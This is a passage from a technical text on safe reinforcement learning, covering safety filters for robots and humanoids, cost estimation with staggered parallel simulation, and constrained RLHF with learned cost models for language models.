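The methods so far adjust the policy until its costs are low enough, but an unsafe action remains possible at every step. Engineers can also put a filter between the policy and the motors. The filter checks each proposed action and changes any that could lead to a violation. Filters suit the strict step-wise constraints described earlier, and they can also protect the robot during training, while the policy is still poor.

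### From a proposed action to a corrected one

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three kinds of filter. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as full braking. Action projection chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one. Action masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions.

All three need a test of whether an action is safe, and the test has to look further ahead than the next step. Consider a cart on a straight track with a wall at 1 metre. Its acceleration can be anything from −1 to 1 m/s², and it keeps each command for 0.1 seconds. Braking fully from speed v takes v²/2 metres, so a cart at position p that is moving towards the wall can still avoid it exactly when p + v²/2 ≤ 1. Suppose the cart is at 0.6 metres, moving at 0.8 m/s, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 1. A projection filter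 then works as follows:

1. It calculates the present stopping point, 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 metres, so the cart is still safe.
2. It predicts the result of the proposed action, which is a position of 0.685 metres and a speed of 0.9 m/s.
3. It calculates the new stopping point, 0.685 + 0.405 = 1.09 metres. The cart would still be 31 centimetres from the wall after this step, but no later action could prevent a collision, so the filter rejects the proposal.
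4. It looks for the closest safe action. An acceleration of a gives a stopping point of 1 + 0.085a + 0.005a², which is at most 1 when a is zero or negative. The closest such value to 1 is 0.
5. The cart coasts to 0.68 metres at 0.8 m/s, and its stopping point is now exactly 1 metre.

A cart that starts safe stays safe under this filter, because every permitted action leads to a state from which full braking still works. But full braking is now the only safe action. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where projection often moved the system to the edge of the safe region and left it few options at the next step.

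A control barrier function expresses the test as a limit on how fast the safety margin may shrink. Let h = 1 − p − v²/2 be the distance between the stopping point and the wall. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant, so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero. For a cart moving towards the wall, the condition becomes a ≤ αh/v − 1. Here h is 0.08, so α = 10 gives the same correction as before, a = 0, while α = 5 requires gentle braking at −0.5. A robot with many motors has a similar inequality for each hazard. If the equations of motion are linear in the motor commands, finding the closest permitted command is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

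Shields and reachability analysis calculate which states are safe. Software usually builds a shield from a finite model of the task and a rule written in temporal logic, working out in advance which actions in each state make it possible to keep the rule. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles continuous states by dividing them into a grid and working backwards from the unsafe cells. Set-based reachability works forwards, tracking the set of all states the robot might reach.

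### What a proof assumes

The guarantee that the cart won't pass the wall assumes that its brakes reach 1 m/s². If they reach only 0.9 m/s², the cart in the example stops 3.6 centimetres beyond the wall. If the position sensor also reads 2 centimetres too low, the cart stops another 2 centimetres further on. A filter that allows for both errors would brake at about −0.6 in the first step instead of coasting. This requires known bounds on the errors, without which no hard guarantee is possible.

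The main methods need different knowledge, as the survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes:

| Method | What the proof needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from a finite model | All states and possible transitions | Practical only for small problems |
| Control barrier function | Equations linear in the commands, bounded disturbances | A valid function is hard to find |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion, bounded disturbances | Infeasible above four state variables |
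| Set-based reachability | Equations of motion, bounds on all uncertainties | Handles only certain shapes of set |
| Predictive control | Equations of motion, bounded disturbances, a region where the robot can stay safe for ever | Moving obstacles are hard to include |

Every method in the table also assumes that the measured state is correct within known bounds, so a proof for a complete robot would have to cover its cameras and the software that interprets them. Humanoid research often leaves out perception. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes one filter that gets obstacle positions from a headset instead of the robot's own sensors, and another that assumes the surroundings are already known.

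The time between updates also matters. *Can I join you?* (2026) uses a barrier filter to keep humanoids apart while they regroup around a human-controlled robot. The filter assumes that this robot stays still between updates. The barrier conditions are strict within each calculation, but the paper explicitly describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

Some proofs also use a weaker definition of safety. In driving, for example, a proof may not cover collisions that other road users make inevitable. An evaluator who counts every collision could then find violations that don't contradict the proof.

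### Proved filters in small simulations

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three kinds of filter on an inverted pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables and two actions. They trained five versions of standard learning algorithms ten times each. The unfiltered agents violated the safety condition even after training converged, but the filtered agents never did. The simulated disturbances stayed within the bounds assumed in the proof, so this result confirms that the filters work as designed but doesn't test the assumptions.

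The experiments also measured the intervention rate, the share of steps in which the filter changes the action. On the drone, replacement had a lower rate than projection and earned the most reward on average. The rate reported for masking describes the size of the set of permitted actions, so it isn't comparable with the other two rates.

Agents learned best when they lost some reward each time the filter intervened. These agents needed the filter least and even earned more reward than the average unfiltered agent. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the solver without a solution, so the filter had to fall back on an earlier result or a backup controller.

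### Learned filters

When no model is available, a filter can learn from data which actions are dangerous. A safety layer, for instance, predicts the next cost as a linear function of the action. If the prediction for two motors is 0.2 + 0.3a₁ + 0.4a₂ and the limit is 0.1, the proposed action (1, 0.5) has a predicted cost of 0.7, which is 0.6 too high. The layer divides this excess by 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 to get 2.4, multiplies that by the weights (0.3, 0.4), and subtracts the result, (0.72, 0.96), from the proposed action. The corrected action (0.28, −0.46) has a predicted cost of 0.1, equal to the limit.

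The arithmetic is exact, but the prediction may be wrong. In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues compared this layer with Recovery RL, which uses a backup policy, and with Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), their own penalty method described earlier. USL corrects the policy's actions in up to 20 small steps. The percentages below are the shares of unsafe steps after training, with rewards in brackets:

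| Task | No safety method | Safety layer | Recovery RL | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 95.3% (1,382) | 12.7% (936) | 15.1% (966) | 0.6% (966) |
| Drone following a circle | 48.4% (249) | 18.8% (206) | 6.2% (229) | 0.2% (242) |
| Point among hazards | 5.4% (13.7) | 5.2% (13.6) | 4.1% (12.2) | 1.5% (6.4) |
| Computing time per action | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms | 0.6 ms | 2.5 ms |

The safety layer hardly helped on Point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the layer's linear approximation and one-step lookahead. Such a layer would also have let the cart accelerate, since the next position was still well clear of the wall. USL was much safer, but on Point it lost more than half of the reward.

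On the Ant task, 0.6% of steps were unsafe when USL used both its action correction and its penalty, compared with 5.1% with the penalty alone and 38.9% with the correction alone. Correction alone may do poorly because a policy trained only for reward can propose actions too far from safe ones for small corrections to fix.

A theorem about an ideal filter doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, by Zhang and colleagues, concerns dead ends, which are states from which failure is inevitable, like the cart's after it accelerates. A network called a safety critic estimates the discounted cost of future failure under the best backup policy. If every dead end leads to failure within 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.9, the true value is at least 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135 in a dead end and zero in a safe state. A threshold of 0.9²⁰ = 0.122 on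 the true value therefore separates dead ends from safe states.

The proof assumes an exact critic and an environment without randomness. The actual critic learns from recorded data, and if it underestimates the danger of a dead end, the filter lets the robot enter it. The method still had some violations in the tests described earlier.

### Why a grid cannot cover a humanoid

With ten points per variable, a grid for the drone's six state variables has 10⁶ cells. A humanoid with 23 degrees of freedom has roughly 46 positions and velocities, so its grid has 10⁴⁶ cells. A computer that processed a billion cells per second would finish the drone's grid in a millisecond and the humanoid's in about 3 × 10²⁹ years. Ten points per variable is also very coarse, and with 100 the drone's grid would have 10¹² cells.

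A reduced model avoids the grid by leaving out most of the body. It may treat the humanoid as a disc on the floor that can instantly move at any commanded velocity. A barrier function for the disc is easy to write down, but the safety proof applies only to the disc. The proof extends to the humanoid if the whole body stays inside the disc and follows the commands closely, but a stumbling robot does not meet both conditions.

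*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) models more of the robot's body. Its filter accounts for the joint movements of TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 degrees of freedom, but not the forces that produce them. Simulations with deliberate model errors test whether the filter still protects the robot under its full dynamics. The filter solves its quadratic program 2,000 times per second, so barrier filters can be fast enough for humanoids.

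Safety can also be proven without storing the safe region. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* simulates a learned backup policy forwards from the current state. If the simulation reaches a small region already proven safe without violating a constraint, the current state is safe too. For the cart, the backup could be full braking, and the small region would be any standstill before the wall. This method requires a model of the dynamics, and a poor backup policy makes the filter reject safe actions. The experiments cover up to ten state variables, which is difficult for earlier provably safe methods but far fewer than 46.

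Neural networks scale further but give up the proof. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, measure harm by a number h that is positive when the robot is in a forbidden area and negative outside it. A network estimates Q(s, a), the lowest peak harm still achievable after taking action a in state s. The exact value satisfies

Q(s, a) = max( h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ),

where s′ is the next state, and an action is safe if Q is at most zero. A second network learns to correct actions by minimising

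(size of the correction)² + λ · max(0, Q + δ),

where δ is a safety margin and λ sets the weight on safety. The networks learn from sampled states instead of covering every cell, so nothing limits their error in states that training missed. The training formula also discounts future harm, which can shift the estimated boundary of the safe region. Zhang and colleagues state that their filter has no formal guarantee.

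FAITH was first tested on the same kind of cart, with walls on both sides, where the exact solution is known. From starting states where safety was possible, FAITH was safe in every episode and almost matched the exact solution's reward. But when the maximum λ was reduced to a quarter of its usual value, only 0.01% of episodes were safe. The barrier filter for the cart doesn't have this weakness, because any positive α is safe if the filter updates fast enough.

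### Filters on a simulated humanoid

Zhang and colleagues then trained FAITH on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. The robot had to follow velocity commands without any part of its body entering protected areas, which could represent people. In a second task, it also received a push at the start. The comparison used a barrier filter on a reduced model, with several values of α, and 4,096 episodes per method:

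| Filter | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: reward | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Reduced model, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Reduced model, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

For walking, the learned filter, FAITH, had two unsafe episodes in 4,096, so its violation rate could still be as high as 0.15% (95% upper bound). The simple filter, the reduced model with α = 1, had twelve unsafe episodes at almost the same reward. The learned filter seems to be better here, but the simple one comes surprisingly close.

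When the robot is pushed, FAITH's lead of 0.9 percentage points over the reduced model could be due to chance, and FAITH earns about 30% less reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that FAITH sacrifices the robot's balance to keep it away from the protected area. Falling doesn't count as unsafe in this experiment, so the ranking could change for a robot that must also avoid damage to itself. The published spread includes variation between episodes but not between training runs.

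### When the filter finds no safe action

Some of the pushed robots may have had no safe action. An evaluator should count such cases separately, because they are not the filter's mistakes. In the cart experiment, the cart's starting position and speed were random values between −1 and 1. According to the stopping-distance formula, the cart cannot stop before the wall from one start in twelve, or about 341 of 4,096. The sample contained 350 such starts. Zhang and colleagues left these out of the safety rate and measured how far past the wall the cart went.

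For the humanoid, nobody knows which pushes make a violation unavoidable, so the comparison of peak harm covers only episodes in which every method failed. Peak harm in these episodes averaged 0.153 for FAITH, between 0.165 and 0.175 for the reduced models, and 0.253 without a filter. The set of episodes depends on which methods are compared, because adding a better method would remove the episodes in which it succeeded.

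A filter may also miss a safe action that exists. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the correction network with a search through 1,025 random actions, the filter became 18 times slower, and the share of safe episodes on a simulated car task fell from 100% to 96.9%. Random search is likely to do worse on a humanoid, because just two possible commands for each of 29 joints give 537 million combinations. A useful report would distinguish states with no safe action from solver failures and missed deadlines, and give both the average and longest computing times.

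### Testing with and without the filter

If a robot with a safety filter violates no constraints, its policy may be safe, or the filter may be constantly correcting an unsafe one. Running the same policy with the filter off, in a setting where violations do no harm, shows which is the case.

A policy that needs little correction has practical advantages. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains a humanoid with a barrier filter and then removes the filter, partly to avoid solving an optimisation problem at every step. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that corrections can push a robot into situations that its training data barely cover. Training with the filter active can help. On the car task, FAITH's reward was 19.2 when its policy learned with the filter active and 9.0 when it learned without it.

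*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents S-3PO, which trains a policy with a projection filter that corrects unsafe actions, then tests the policy without the filter. The filter uses a safety index that rises as the robot gets closer to danger. At each step, S-3PO calculates an "imaginary cost", the difference between the index that the proposed action would have produced and the index after the correction. Training limits the largest imaginary cost in each episode to zero, so the policy learns about dangers that the filter kept it from encountering.

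The experiments include plain TRPO, TRPO with the safeguard, and S-3PO. These are episodic costs at the end of training, averaged over two runs:

| Task | Method | Cost with safeguard | Cost without safeguard | Interventions per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 pillars | TRPO | – | 3.16 | – |
| | TRPO with safeguard | 0.07 | 0.69 | 35 |
| | S-3PO | 0.00 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | TRPO | – | 0.36 | – |
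| | TRPO with safeguard | 0.35 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| | S-3PO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | TRPO | – | 0.24 | – |
| | TRPO with safeguard | 0.21 | 0.35 | 3.2 |
| | S-3PO | 0.27 | 0.34 | 3.2 |

On Point, the results fit the intended explanation. TRPO relied on the safeguard in about a third of its steps and became much less safe without it, while S-3PO rarely needed it. S-3PO's safer behavior lowered the reward without the safeguard from TRPO's 2.62 to 2.03. But with eight hazards instead of pillars, S-3PO had a higher cost without the safeguard (0.17) than TRPO trained with it (0.09).

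The safeguard's proof assumes an exact model, a time step close to zero, a vehicle that can produce any acceleration within its bounds, and only one dangerous obstacle at a time. With TRPO on Point, the cost with the safeguard on rose from 0.002 with one pillar to 0.04 with four and 0.07 with eight, as one would expect when obstacles are close enough together to break the last assumption.

Legged robots fit these assumptions even less well. On Ant, the safeguard alone barely reduced TRPO's cost, so S-3PO's zero cost probably comes from what its policy learned. TRPO's low intervention rate with the safeguard doesn't indicate safety here, because the safeguard evidently missed most unsafe actions. On Walker, S-3PO had a higher cost with the safeguard than plain TRPO had without one, which contradicts Sun and colleagues' description of their method as free of violations during training.

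The findings of zero violations without the safeguard also come from short tests. Each run's final test had 10,000 steps, or ten full-length episodes. Even if all 20 episodes from two runs had no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate per episode would be 14%.

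## Cost measurement in massively parallel simulation

Researchers have often judged a safe training method by two or three training runs, partly because simulation has been slow. Older benchmarks simulate robots on CPUs, which generate data more slowly than a GPU can train on it. A training run of 500 million steps takes about seven hours at 20,000 simulated steps per second and nearly two days at 3,000. The main CRAX comparison tests eight methods on eight tasks at three levels, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 1,920 such runs.

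### Thousands of robots on one chip

Newer simulators run the physics on the GPU too. The documentation of MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, describes a version called MJX that can advance many copies of a scene in a single call. One example there simulates a ball thrown at 100 different speeds at once. CRAX uses MJX and runs simulation and training as a single program.

Tomilin and colleagues compared the simulation speeds of CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on the same computer, using three tasks that exist in both. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few copies of the environment, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, and the computer ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX kept getting faster as the number of copies rose into the thousands. It reached about 340,000 steps per second with the humanoid and about 1 million on the other two tasks, 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's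 highest speed.

The CRAX paper reports that CRAX completes its full evaluation in two weeks on one GPU and estimates that Safety-Gymnasium would need close to a year. Both figures are rough. One PPO run on the robot arm task took 13 minutes, and 1,920 runs of that length would take about 17 days. The one-year estimate matches the smallest measured speed ratio, 25. With a ratio of 180, Safety-Gymnasium would need about seven years.

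A faster simulator is useful only if it gives similar results. To check this, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the same speed-limit task for the four-legged Ant in both benchmarks, with ten runs of 2 million steps each. Both versions ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around the limit of 25, although CRAX reached its final reward in about half as many steps. Some discrepancy was likely because the simulators handle contacts differently and the two PPO programs also differ. The check covers only one task, where cost depends on speed alone, so it is weak evidence for tasks where cost comes from contact.

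### Short fragments and whole episodes

With thousands of environments, waiting for complete episodes before each update would waste most of the data. If 2,000 robots each complete a 1,000-step episode, a single batch contains 2 million steps, and a 10-million-step training run has only five updates. Each robot therefore takes just a few steps between updates. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) collects 10 steps from each of 2,000 environments per update, which gives 500 updates from the same 10 million steps.

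Short fragments also work well for ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) trained a robot arm to stack cubes in episodes of 100 steps. With fragments of 8 or 16 steps, the arm reached a 75% success rate in less than half the time it needed with complete episodes. It never reached that rate with fragments of 4 steps or fewer.

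The cost limit in safe reinforcement learning applies to all 1,000 steps of an episode, but each fragment covers only 10. If all the robots start together and no episode ends early, the first episodes finish at the 100th update, and the algorithm gets new episodic costs only five times in 500 updates.

Those costs are also out of date, because each completed episode contains ten steps from each of 100 successive policies. If training steadily reduces the episodic cost from 100 to 25 over those updates, completed episodes will have an average cost of about 62, even though the current policy already meets a limit of 25.

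The algorithm could instead calculate the cost per step in each batch and compare it with the limit per step, as CRAX does when it updates its multipliers. This works only if the batch covers all parts of the episode evenly. Suppose a robot starts in an open area, reaches the hazards after 200 steps, and then incurs an average cost of 0.05 per step, for an episodic cost of 40. If all robots start together, the algorithm estimates an episodic cost of zero from the first 20 batches and 50 from the next 80. It therefore relaxes the constraint while the robots cross the open area and tightens it too much afterwards.

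Starting all episodes at the same time can also harm learning in general. Bharthulwar and colleagues explain that the agent trains first on only the beginnings of episodes, then on only later parts, and may forget what it learned about the beginnings before it sees them again.

### Adding up costs across fragments

Bharthulwar and colleagues solve this problem by staggering the environments, so that different robots are at different points in the episode. Lim and Yoo use the same arrangement to estimate episodic cost. With 2,000 environments, episodes of 1,000 steps and fragments of 10 steps, it works as follows:

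1. The program divides the environments into 100 groups of 20. Before training, it advances the groups to steps 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 990, for example with random actions.
2. Every robot follows the current policy for 10 steps. The first group covers steps 0 to 9, the second covers steps 10 to 19, and the last covers steps 990 to 999.
3. The algorithm averages the fragment costs within each group and adds up the 100 averages. The sum is the estimated episodic cost.
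4. The algorithm updates the policy. The group that has reached step 1,000 starts new episodes, and the other groups continue from where they are.

Suppose that 50 of the 2,000 fragments contain six unsafe steps each and the rest contain none. The average cost per fragment is 300/2,000 = 0.15, and an episode is 100 fragments long, so the estimated episodic cost is 15. The current policy chose all 20,000 actions used in this estimate, although no robot has completed an episode under it.

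The estimate can be more precise than one from the same number of steps in complete episodes. In this example, its standard error is about 2.1. The same 20,000 steps would make only 20 complete episodes, and if their costs had a standard deviation of 30, as in earlier examples, the standard error would be 6.7. Spreading the steps over more robots helps because unsafe steps tend to cluster in episodes with crowded layouts, so many steps from one episode provide less information than the same number from different episodes. If unsafe fragments were scattered independently, the two estimates would be equally precise.

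The same choice affects the policy update. ICLR Blogposts' *Effect of Parallel Environments and Rollout Steps in PPO* compares batches of 1,024 steps on a pendulum task, collected either by 4 environments over 256 steps or by 16 environments over 64 steps. With the 256-step fragments, the policy changes computed from separate batches were more often strongly opposed.

Lim and Yoo leave a fallen robot frozen until its group restarts, so that new episodes don't start at irregular times. This wastes some computation but keeps the data in fixed-size arrays, which GPUs process efficiently. It also fits the definition of episodic cost, since a robot adds no more cost after it falls.

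### Tightening the limit

An estimate from a sample can be too low, so Lim and Yoo add a margin for sampling error and require the total to stay within the limit. They calculate the margin with the empirical Bernstein bound, introduced earlier for testing trained policies. To apply it, they multiply each fragment's cost by 100, which gives a separate estimate of the episodic cost, between 0 and 1,000, for each fragment.

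In the example, these 2,000 estimates have a standard deviation of about 94. With a permitted error of 5%, the margin is

94 · √(2 ln 40 / 2,000) + 7 · 1,000 · ln 40 / (3 · 1,999) = 5.7 + 4.3 = 10.0.

An estimate of 15 therefore only just satisfies the limit of 25. The margin shrinks with more environments, so the algorithm can accept higher estimates.

A second margin accounts for an error that staggering can't remove. The current policy chose every action in the fragments, but earlier policies determined where most of the fragments began. If those policies kept farther from hazards than the current one does, the fragments will start in safer places than the current policy would have reached by itself, and the cost estimate will be too low. Lim and Yoo train a neural network to estimate how much more or less often the current policy would have reached each starting state. They weight the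 fragments accordingly and tighten the limit further if the weighted cost is higher than the unweighted cost.

Under their theorem, a policy satisfies the constraint with at least 95% probability if its cost estimate plus the margins stays within the limit. This assumes that the second margin is large enough, which a learned network can't guarantee. The theorem also covers only the policy that collected the batch, which the next update changes. Even if every assumption held, a 5% error rate would allow about 25 wrong estimates in 500 updates.

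### Results with constrained policy optimisation

The main experiment trained CPO on a version of Point Goal, with eight runs per setting and results averaged over the last ten updates. With 2,000 environments and ordinary resets, CPO used the cost of the most recently completed episodes as its estimate until new episodes finished. It ended with a reward of 15.1 and a cost of 55.5, more than twice the limit. With staggered resets and costs added across fragments, it earned almost the same reward, 14.6, with a cost of 27.1.

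This comparison changes both the resets and the cost estimate, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But the reward barely changed, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from better control of cost.

The table below gives the results with staggered resets for different numbers of environments. The second column extends the worked example and gives the highest estimate the first margin would allow, again assuming six unsafe steps in every unsafe fragment.

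| Environments | Highest allowed estimate (example) | Reward and cost without tightening | Reward and cost with tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15.0 | 14.6 at 27.1 | 7.6 at 13.9 |
| 4,000 | 18.4 | 17.3 at 26.3 | 13.4 at 20.0 |
| 8,000 | 20.6 | 21.2 at 27.0 | 18.8 at 21.2 |
| 16,000 | 22.0 | 23.1 at 25.7 | 22.3 at 22.7 |
| 32,000 | 23.0 | 23.8 at 25.1 | 23.4 at 23.1 |

Without tightening, the average cost was slightly above the limit in every setting. With tightening, it was always below the limit, but with 2,000 environments the reward fell by almost half. The measured costs are close to those in the second column, which suggests that tightening works much like training with a lower limit. They are this close partly by chance, because the pattern of violations in the example is invented.

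The margin seems larger than necessary with 2,000 environments. Without tightening, CPO exceeded the limit by only 2.1, but tightening lowered the cost by 13.2. Training with a limit of about 22 might have been enough to satisfy the constraint, with much less loss of reward. Lim and Yoo did not include this comparison, which would show whether the statistical calculation is worth the effort.

When they tested the two margins separately, the margin for sampling error produced most of the improvement. The margin for starting states had little effect, with costs between 25.7 and 27.1. They suggest testing that margin on more complex tasks, where old policies may have more influence on where fragments begin.

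Lim and Yoo also estimated the cost with a network that predicts future cost from each state, but this was less reliable. With 8,000 environments and tightening, the cost was still 26.9, because the margins don't account for errors in the network's predictions.

### More environments or longer fragments

More environments also produce more data, since each still takes ten steps per update. Over 500 updates, 8,000 environments produce 40 million steps and 2,000 produce 10 million. Part of the higher reward in the table comes from this extra data, as the results without tightening confirm.

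Longer fragments are another way to use more data per update. With 80,000 steps per update and tightening, training with 2,000 environments and 40-step fragments gave a reward of 16.4 and a cost of 16.4, while 8,000 environments and 10-step fragments gave a reward of 18.8 and a cost of 21.2. The margin depends on the number of environments, so lengthening the fragments reduces it less than adding environments does.

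For the same number of steps, the parallel methods generally earned lower rewards than standard training with complete episodes. With 8,000 environments, however, they reached comparable rewards in much less time. This tradeoff makes sense in a simulator, where steps take little compute, but not on a physical robot.

The method also assumes that the groups stay evenly spread over the episode, and Lim and Yoo have not extended it to irregular resets. They warn that tightening several limits at once may make an agent too cautious to learn.

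Staggering may matter less for robots that fall often. Bharthulwar and colleagues found that staggering made little difference for a walking humanoid, whose falls already spread the environments over different parts of the episode. But they measured only success and reward, so it is unclear whether random falls spread the environments evenly enough for a good cost estimate.

### Tuning sweeps

Fast simulation also lets researchers check whether a ranking depends on their choice of settings. CRAX took its basic PPO settings from software tuned for robots that walk without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues then varied five of these settings one at a time on three tasks, with three runs of 300 million steps for each value. The settings in their tables amount to 378 runs, and simulation alone would take about 66 days for all of them at Safety-Gymnasium's highest measured speed.

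As described earlier, a tighter limit on changes to an action's probability more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push. The sweep allows a fairer comparison with FOCOPS than the benchmark's main results, because both methods trained for the same number of steps:

| Setting on Point Push | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 25.3 at 24.6 | 50.3 at 24.2 |
| Limit on probability changes reduced from 0.3 to 0.1 | 81.2 at 24.9 | Does not use this setting |
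| Bonus for randomness raised from 0.005 to 0.02 | 70.1 at 25.0 | 29.3 at 24.8 |

The entries are rewards and costs. With the original settings, FOCOPS earned twice the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, but either change to those settings put PPO-Lagrangian well ahead. The larger bonus for randomness helped PPO-Lagrangian and hurt FOCOPS, so a comparison can favor one method even when every method uses the same settings.

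A second sweep varied the settings specific to each safety method, with 500 million steps per run. FOCOPS's best reward on Point Push rose to 71.2, still below PPO-Lagrangian's 81.2 after 300 million steps. Three runs is a small sample, but PPOPID and P3O improved by similar amounts with the tighter limit on probability changes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. FOCOPS might still match PPO-Lagrangian if several of its settings were changed together, which neither sweep tested.

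Costs varied much less than rewards across configurations. On Point Goal and Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in nearly every configuration. The limit was harder to meet on the robot arm task. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose to 32.0 without a bonus for randomness, and P3O exceeded the limit even with its original settings, with a cost of 32.2.

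## Language models and learned costs

No program can count the harm in a language model's answer the way a simulator counts the steps a robot spends in a hazard. Researchers therefore train a second model, the cost model, to predict how harmful people would judge an answer to be, and they apply the constraint to its predictions.

### An answer as an episode

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. In CMDP terms, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The current state and action fully determine the next state, which is the old text plus the new token. The cost model usually scores only the finished answer, so the cost is zero until the last token.

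A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens, too many to check. It gives almost all of them a negligible probability, though, so a few samples per prompt show how it usually responds. A test misses more by leaving out whole kinds of prompt. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in a hundred wordings but comply when somebody asks for the same thing as a scene in a novel. For the same effort, an evaluator usually learns more from one answer to each of 1,000 different prompts than from ten answers to each of 100.

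### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains a single reward model on people's overall preferences between answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harm:

1. Annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm.
2. They compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Detailed instructions for a crime may win the first comparison and lose the second.
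3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harm comparisons and the safety labels.
4. PPO-Lagrangian trains the language model to earn reward while keeping the average predicted cost within a limit.

The cost model gives each answer y a number C(y), which can be negative. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the training fits two probabilities:

P(y is more harmful than y′) = σ(C(y) − C(y′))

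P(y is harmful) = σ(C(y)).

The comparisons determine only the differences between costs. The safety labels set the zero point so that a cost of 0 means a 50% chance that people would call the answer harmful, and a cost of −3 means about a 5% chance.

The multiplier follows a variant of the usual Lagrangian update,

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C − d),

where C is a moving average of the cost model's scores, d is the limit and α is a step size. If α is 0.04 and the average is 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 8%, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.8%. After a long safe period has reduced the multiplier, it therefore responds slowly to new harm.

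Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, with a cost limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Their test prompts covered the 14 categories and included some from public datasets and some from deliberate attacks. Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model's helpfulness rating in human comparisons also rose by 364 Elo points, so the drop in harmful answers didn't come simply from refusing to answer. On the usual scale, that gain corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model.

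They also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4's evaluation, none improved helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier did.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji et al., 2025) extends the method to models that take both images and text, and reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. These percentages don't show what share of the answers is still harmful. As in the original method, the multiplier responds to a moving average of predicted cost, so the constraint's main weakness remains.

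### What the average permits

Suppose the cost model gives 90 of 100 answers a score of −1 and the other 10 a score of +9. The average is zero, so the model meets a limit of zero, although 10% of its answers are almost certainly harmful. A limit of −3 doesn't rule out harmful answers either. If 80% of answers score −5 and 20% score +5, the average is −3.

Negative costs allow a policy to meet a limit on average cost while still giving harmful answers. In Safety Gym, no step can have a cost below zero, so a policy with an average cost of zero never enters a hazard. With a cost model, the negative cost of a very harmless answer can offset the positive cost of a harmful one. Under a limit of zero, 99% of answers can be harmful if they score +0.1 and the remaining 1% score −10.

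Dai and colleagues first aimed for C(y) ≤ 0 for every answer, but constrained the average cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee a condition on every possible answer. An average allows low-cost answers to offset unsafe ones, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one of their experiments, the starting model already had an average cost below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint didn't make the model safer because the constraint was already satisfied.

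### Stricter constraints

Peng and colleagues' remedy, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(0, C), so safe answers no longer earn credit for negative costs. During training, a safe answer is scored by its reward alone, and an unsafe one by its reward minus λ times its cost. In the same experiment, the number of unsafe answers fell.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses sampling error. Its method, HC-RLHF, reserves some prompts and trains on the rest with a deliberately strict cost limit. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the reserved prompts. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Chittepu and colleagues applied it to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and report that it produced safe models with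 high probability and improved on earlier methods in both harmlessness and helpfulness.

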